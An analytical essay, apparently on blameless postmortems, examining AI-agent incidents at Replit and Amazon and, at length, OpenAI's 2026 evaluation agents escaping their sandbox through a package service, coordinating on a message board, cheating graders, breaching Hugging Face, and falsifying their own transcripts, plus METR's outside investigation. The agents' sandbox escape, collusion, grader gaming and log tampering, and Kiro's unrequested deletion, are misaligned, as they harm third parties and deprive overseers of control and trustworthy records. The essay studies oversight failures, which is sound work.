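Better training for users would have achieved little, because Lemkin had already tried to be careful by ordering a freeze, and Replit sold its product to people who were not programmers. A better model would make deletions rarer, but even rare errors can still happen often in a widely used product. As a hypothetical example, an agent that wrongly deletes a database in one of every 100,000 sessions would do so ten times a month if customers ran a million sessions a month. With separate databases, those errors would destroy only test data. The permissions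 are therefore the most useful cause to fix, but Replit also needed the documentation fix to stop the agent from giving false advice about recovery.

"User error" is a poor summary of the AWS incident even by Amazon's own account, because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which is a fault in access control. Amazon has not disclosed whether the engineer had also set up the role. Other competent engineers with the same role could have made the same mistake. Amazon publicly blamed the user, but its fix suits a system fault, since peer review applies to everyone with production access and not only to that engineer.

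The agent's role still matters, even though Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have deleted the environment with the same permissions. An ordinary script deletes what its author specified, whereas Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are correct, selected deletion as the way to solve a problem. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many production changes engineers made with and without agents, and how many of each went wrong.

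Peer review could prevent a repeat if the reviewer sees the agent's proposed deletion before it happens. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by agents. A tired colleague can also approve a bad change. Safety would depend less on anyone's attention if the agent had fewer permissions than its operator and could not delete live environments. Amazon may have done this too, since it did not list all of its safeguards.

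### Decisions by managers

Critics can object that blameless postmortems protect managers as well as engineers. If nobody may be accused, a postmortem can describe a badly configured role but omit who wanted agents in production so soon. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pressing the rest to use AI and then blaming them for supervising it badly. He advises companies on their AWS bills and is openly polemical, but he also credits AWS with handling ordinary outages well. He was struck by how defensive Amazon became once AI was involved.

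A postmortem can stay blameless and still list a management decision as a contributing factor, in the same neutral terms as an engineer's action. The writer could note that managers set a target for AI use before the company had settled its approval rules for agents, and assume that the managers also acted reasonably on what they knew. The reviewers would still need evidence that the target mattered, for example from engineers who felt unable to work without the tool or skipped a check to save time. No public evidence shows that the 80 per cent target influenced the engineers in December.

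Amazon prepared a briefing note for an internal meeting in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its shopping site in one week. Under "contributing factors", the note listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Fortune (2026) attributes the same observation to CNBC.

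Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed user error, though it admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

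If the engineer would not have made the change without the tool's advice, the advice was a contributing factor, along with the old wiki page and the weak limits on the damage. Amazon may have had a good reason to edit the note, since a draft linking AI to a series of incidents would have been wrong if only one involved it. In that case, narrowing the entry to that incident would have corrected the error. Deleting the entry also removed the part managers could act on, the admission that engineers were using the tools before the company had worked out how to use them safely.

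## OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident was far more serious than the Kiro outage, but OpenAI published its postmortem, while Amazon kept its own private. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the main record of the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a blog post from the same day, is blunter in places. Both describe the agents' behaviour in detail but don't explain why staff who saw warning signs let the tests continue.

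### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To succeed, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents ran on two models. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, with more safeguards.

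OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package service that was connected to the internet. They found ways to use it to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. They then searched online for answers to their tasks, inferred that Hugging Face might store some, and found exposed login credentials belonging to its users.

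Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used those credentials together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. No person had told them to attack anyone. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

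### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team | Left both routes open |
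| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call responders | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders and the leaders of incident response | Took it offline, closed some routes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Whoever approved the restart | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
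| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Security responders | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | Security responders | Linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that, contrary to OpenAI's intention, depended on online files it could not open. The agent tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access and failed, but discovered that it could save files there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents found the note.

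An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, including instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, how the team interpreted the activity, or whether the team told anyone. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He writes that on 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model that could use Artifactory and read the messages that earlier models had left. If someone had closed the message board in late May, the model that later led the attack might never have learned from it.

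The alert on 27 June came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool. The on-call responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. They still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, and it is unclear who received it or whether the responders could have stopped the run themselves. The responders may also have underestimated the problem. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI describes responders finding the unauthorised account only after the July outage.

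By 5 July, responders had found that the agents had created their own account and installed software that let them run commands on the service. They preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. However, OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May, but this information had not reached the leaders when they considered whether a restart was safe.

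OpenAI missed its clearest chance on 7 July, when it resumed the evaluations. It only had to keep them switched off a little longer. OpenAI doesn't say who decided to resume. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet by another route. OpenAI had treated the compromise as a flaw in a server. If a contractor had broken into the same server, the company would presumably have repaired it and also suspended the contractor until it understood what he was doing. OpenAI later described a similar mistake in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, writing that it had at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways the company had not intended.

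No control at OpenAI appears to have flagged the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal network. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of a research cluster.

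OpenAI connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted the company so it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach.

### What OpenAI found about the causes

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The dataset's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

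This does not prove that impossible tasks cause break-ins, because agents with easier tasks probably finished sooner and had less reason to look for help. OpenAI also found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Both results suggest that the agents needed an acceptable way to give up.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read the public documentation for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

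OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training, in which a model receives a reward for completing a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, copied the original and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

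OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. Training a similar model without those rewards and rerunning the evaluation would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

The evaluation also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. OpenAI deliberately left out some of these, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden the capabilities the test was meant to measure. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only alerted staff would not have lowered a model's score. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

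OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had trained the model to persist, the dataset's creators had warned about impossible tasks, and staff had seen the messages in May.

### The action plan

OpenAI's plan has four parts:

- **Security.** OpenAI is restricting internet access from its research systems, running risky code in stronger sandboxes and adding a second, independent layer of network controls. It is also developing a tool to stop a whole class of evaluations at once.
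- **Monitoring.** It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation.
- **Alignment.** New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its return.

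The technical report introduces the security, monitoring and incident-response measures as "Changes made", but OpenAI was still developing several of them in August. These included the shutdown tool and the escalation rules, the two that would have helped most on 27 June.

One change is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. An engineer who is unsure now has to pause it. The rule still depends on the monitor classing the alert as severe, and nobody had classed the network scan that way.

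The second and third parts of the plan could also interfere with each other. The experiments by Baker and colleagues showed that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide that reasoning. If OpenAI's new training penalises what models write in their chain of thought, it could weaken the evidence that the company's monitors use.

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. On 29 October it published the results of a replay in which it ran the agents' recorded behaviour past the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders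 time to interrupt the activity". Only OpenAI appears to have tested the claim, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It is also unclear which event OpenAI counted as the start of the escape. According to the technical report, the agents first gained internet access after the rebuild about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private data. An alert half an hour after that access would have come three days before the breach, so OpenAI may have counted from a later event, probably on 9 July. A live case in September is better evidence, although OpenAI also reported that one itself. Its monitors flagged a different escape within 15 minutes, and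 a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

A prompt alert helps only if someone acts on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly identified its source.

### What the report leaves out about people

OpenAI identifies people only by their roles, as is usual in a blameless postmortem. It also deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrass it, including the advice of 27 June and the hours that passed before the shutdown on 19 July. But a blameless postmortem should also explain why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. Engineers at Etsy described what they had expected and assumed, whereas OpenAI reports what its staff decided and almost nothing about why.

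OpenAI says the technical report concentrates on technical lessons and that the company is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. The technical report says some missed early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, OpenAI says they "should have", conceding that the response fell short, and lists weaknesses in escalation among the contributing causes.

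As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the separate review. It has announced new procedures instead. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure.

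New procedures do not explain why the existing ones failed. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents. A review of the process would have to establish whether the staff involved were unaware of the plan, thought it did not apply to a test, or lacked the authority to use it, because each problem would require a different fix.

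Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the warnings in May and June. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of what the models did, but OpenAI hired it to assist its outside lawyers, so legal privilege may protect some of that work from disclosure, as in the Cruise case.

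### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian has criticised talk of "rogue agents" as an excuse for poor engineering. OpenAI mostly calls the models "misaligned", but his objection also applies to that word if it draws attention away from the company's choices. OpenAI answers that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about.

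That answer is only partly convincing. OpenAI could have limited the damage even though it couldn't have repaired a flaw it didn't know about. Many research workloads shared a single login to Artifactory by design, the monitors were off, and the evaluations restarted two days after responders had found that the agents controlled the service. These engineering and management failures don't explain why the agents went looking for other people's systems, so OpenAI was right to investigate the agents' training too.

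The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. The companion blog post quotes the agents' chain of thought and messages at length, which largely resolves the first complaint but not the second. OpenAI does not seem to have replied to him.

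Mowshowitz had made a related criticism in July, arguing in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the model had not tried hard to cover its tracks and that "OpenAI just didn't look". The August findings largely support him. Some agents had tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but OpenAI found the logs used by its graders and monitors intact and saw little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

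Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. For example, OpenAI reports that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. That setup is a useful safeguard, but a model that behaves well only under certain instructions may behave badly again in the next test that omits them. The third part of OpenAI's plan does try to change the models themselves, but its success will be harder to measure than the speed of an alert.

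Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that OpenAI's own report "makes the case against self-monitoring" and called for enforceable safeguards. The Western Journal reported in *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI's report does show that internal monitoring failed in this case, but an outside supervisor would have done better only with access to the same alerts and the power to stop a run.

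*OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian article from Mediafax, relays a later Reuters report of broader complaints about security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company said that employees' concerns had reached its executives and board. Some said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools and invests heavily in protection. The sources were anonymous and many of their concerns were about leaks of confidential information, so the report does not show that executives foresaw the July breach. But the complaints are a reason to ask what managers knew, which the published review does not settle.

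### Applying the working test

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the on-call staff had enough information to be worried and had time to act. It is less clear how much authority they had, because OpenAI says only that they "advised". They may not have known what another team had seen in May.

The substitution test mostly supports the on-call staff. ExploitGym is designed to make models hack, so a network scan from one of its runs could look like part of the evaluation. In August, OpenAI was still developing rules on which agent behaviour required a response. Eight days after the alert, responders including the company's incident leaders had much clearer evidence of a compromise, and the evaluations still resumed within two days. It is hard to blame the on-call staff for a judgement that the organisation then repeated with better information. The test does not fully clear them, because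 they had recognised that agents were using a package service to reach other systems, and a cautious engineer could have asked for a pause until someone explained why.

OpenAI has not publicly blamed these employees, so it has not made them scapegoats. But their advice is the most specific human decision in the technical report, which leaves out the context that might justify it. If their names became public, readers would know that they had let the run continue but not what anyone had told them about such cases.

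The models were a cause of the harm. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. An ordinary program could not have made that choice, and OpenAI has good reason to change how it trains such models.

Replacing the main model would not have been enough. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced part of the attack in the same environment. On 19 July, agents running a third model found keys earlier agents had left and used them to regain control of Artifactory. The large improvement under production instructions also suggests the test conditions mattered a lot.

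After identifying the research model, OpenAI also examined its own network, monitoring and training, so it did not use the model as a scapegoat for the technical failures. It scrutinised management much less. It reviewed millions of records of model behaviour but has published no explanation from whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

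## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the breach while its own review was under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and worked for METR under contract. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI commented on several drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

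METR took no fee. OpenAI did provide free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth of them to analyse the evidence.

### Three visits to OpenAI

OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. It later invited the investigators back twice, which made six days in all.

| Visit in 2026 | New evidence | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board, late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
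| 5 and 6 August | Answers about how OpenAI had selected the data | Approximate times for the agents' actions; that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Who had written and read most messages; that agents had altered some of the records |

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. They had also spoken in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

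OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this left out, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then assembled a larger set with a simple search for runs that had used the main message board. When the investigators tested this set with another 100 random messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a probable author for nearly all the others.

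On 3 August, METR asked OpenAI for broader data but offered to proceed without it if the report stated the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer, and it supplied the fuller set only after the second visit. A report published in early August would have missed that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts it relied on.

### The terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators:

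1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the test they were taking, contribute to their behaviour?

METR had recently published its own list of topics for such investigations. The agreement left out three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes.

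All seven questions are about the agents or their test, not OpenAI's staff. The agreed period includes 27 June, when on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop, but the questions gave the investigators no reason to ask why. Nearly all the investigators' transcripts were from 7 July or later. The outside investigation therefore could not explain the staff decisions that OpenAI's own report leaves unexplained.

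OpenAI requested the seventh question. It was worth asking, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. But the question widened the investigation to include a test that others had built, while OpenAI's training of the model stayed out of scope. OpenAI discussed that training in its own report, but METR could not verify what it said.

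OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

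To guard against misleading cuts, METR stated on the title page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is better than silent editing, but readers have to take METR's word for it. METR also could not easily publish the missing material later, because its security rules put companies' internal incidents in the most sensitive of four classes of information, alongside model designs and release dates (METR, 2026).

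### A different motive

The investigators found that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to have a goal other than stealing answers. Theft of answers had been the obvious explanation in July, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave that account, based on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed by then.

The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board worked together to find a way to cheat that would work for all of them. They had one within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary on Redwood's website. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, because they wrongly expected it to check for cheating.

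The attack was part of a larger joint project. One agent coordinated much of the cheating research and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents deliberately gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. About 700 agents joined in all.

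The evidence for the motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system labelled the reasons it found in their chains of thought, sometimes several per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When the system had to pick one main motive per agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to inspect the labels closely and thought the two motives often overlapped. The figures are good evidence that many agents were curious about the grader, but the split between 60 and 30 is only a rough estimate.

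The agents' motive affects which fixes would help. If they had wanted to steal the answers, OpenAI might have responded by hiding the answers better, but they could already produce them. The motive METR found supports OpenAI's plan to reward models for reporting a broken task.

The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that one of them will report the rest.

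### Records that the agents had altered

Some of the logs in this case were false, although investigators usually trust a log of an agent's actions more than the agent's explanation of them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, agents had interfered with the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed a result that the recorded command had not produced.

All the alterations that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL". The agents had to prepare each deception with earlier actions, which remained visible. The agents did not seem interested in falsifying their chains of thought.

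OpenAI found that the logs used by its graders and monitors were intact. If "intact" means that nobody edited them afterwards, they could still contain entries that were false when written. METR also found no successful edits to earlier entries, although many agents tried.

METR could not rule out subtler alterations. Its automated search missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about, and a successful enough alteration might leave no sign in the transcript. Technical resets had also erased some of the agents' activity, and METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of what happened on the board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, partly because they had little reason to.

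The best protection is to compare records that different parties control. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB checked Uber's data against Volvo's recorders. METR could compare the transcripts with the message board, but both came from OpenAI's systems. One finding had outside support, because the transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the date Hugging Face itself gave.

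### Analysis by a model that had taken part

The three investigators could not read all the evidence themselves in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. These agents classified the transcripts, picked out passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

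These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. A human reviewer would probably have seen that those agents were taking part in the break-in and had no authority to approve it.

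METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have detected a lie. Reading about agents that cooperated against the rules might have made the analysis agents more likely to do the same.

Some of METR's results are less vulnerable to these problems than others. The investigators estimated the number of messages with simple pattern-matching. They also checked about 139,000 of their reconstructed times against known ones, and the median error was 12 seconds, although a few estimates were off by hours. The figure of 700 attackers and the descriptions of motive and deception warrant more caution because they depended on the model's classifications and judgement.

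A model from another developer would have removed the risk that Sol was covering for copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines could have avoided both problems if it was capable enough. METR does not report trying this. It argues that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. This is convincing given the volume of data, though much of the time pressure came from the terms of the visit.

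### How independent the investigation was

METR removed one incentive to please OpenAI by refusing a fee, but it still depends on good relations with AI companies, which decide whether to give it access. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They write that this awareness affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

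The admission is unusually candid, and the concern behind it is reasonable, because an investigator without subpoena power can only work if companies keep inviting it. But METR does not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot allow for them. The most likely effect is on emphasis and tone, which determine what most readers remember. The NTSB faces less of this pressure because it can subpoena evidence.

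METR had set out the access that a thorough inquiry would need, according to The Decoder. Much of it was missing at OpenAI.

| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main board |
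| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, but no inquiry into how staff had handled the warnings |
| Automated searches of training data | None; training was out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, tests that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

OpenAI had a sensible safety reason to block access to the main model, and it told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. But the block prevented METR from rerunning most of the agents under changed conditions.

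An investigation is fully independent only if the organisation under scrutiny does not control its scope, its access to evidence or what it publishes. OpenAI had substantial control over all three, so the arrangement as a whole can't fairly be called independent. The investigators' analysis can be, because they reached their own conclusions.

There is still a good case for accepting limited access early. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. It published about six weeks after the breach, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on the Tempe crash. OpenAI also provided more data after criticism of what it had first shared, and an outsider who had refused the original terms would never have seen the additional data. But an early inquiry may take the place of a fuller one. No outsider appears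 to have since investigated the causes in training or the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

California has since sought answers that METR could not. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed the case.

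OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. He listed publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" among the company's responses to the breach, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR's report shows that OpenAI opened some of its records, but it is not evidence that the company's safeguards were adequate, because the terms of the investigation excluded that question.

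California does not need OpenAI's invitation to investigate. It served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is still directly relevant to whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, which METR had wanted such investigations to determine.

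### The dismissal of three researchers

About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak described himself as OpenAI's "main technical point of contact" with METR. Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation of the breach.

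The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began searching for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

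Balesni says OpenAI's security investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
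| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from it |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, later opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it |

OpenAI says that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not published details. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

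### Blame, candour and future witnesses

No published account suggests that OpenAI blamed Korbak, Balesni or Wang for the breach. The company's accusation against them concerns confidential information, so they were not scapegoats for the breach. It is impossible to judge whether they were scapegoats for the leak without knowing who leaked the information. OpenAI has not publicly said that they did.

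It is also unclear whether OpenAI punished them for candour. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, and he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI replied that the work required "a high degree of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers' claim that OpenAI put nothing in writing strengthens their case, as does an apparent contradiction about why Wang lost her job. She says the company told her it was for accessing the executive's email, but its spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

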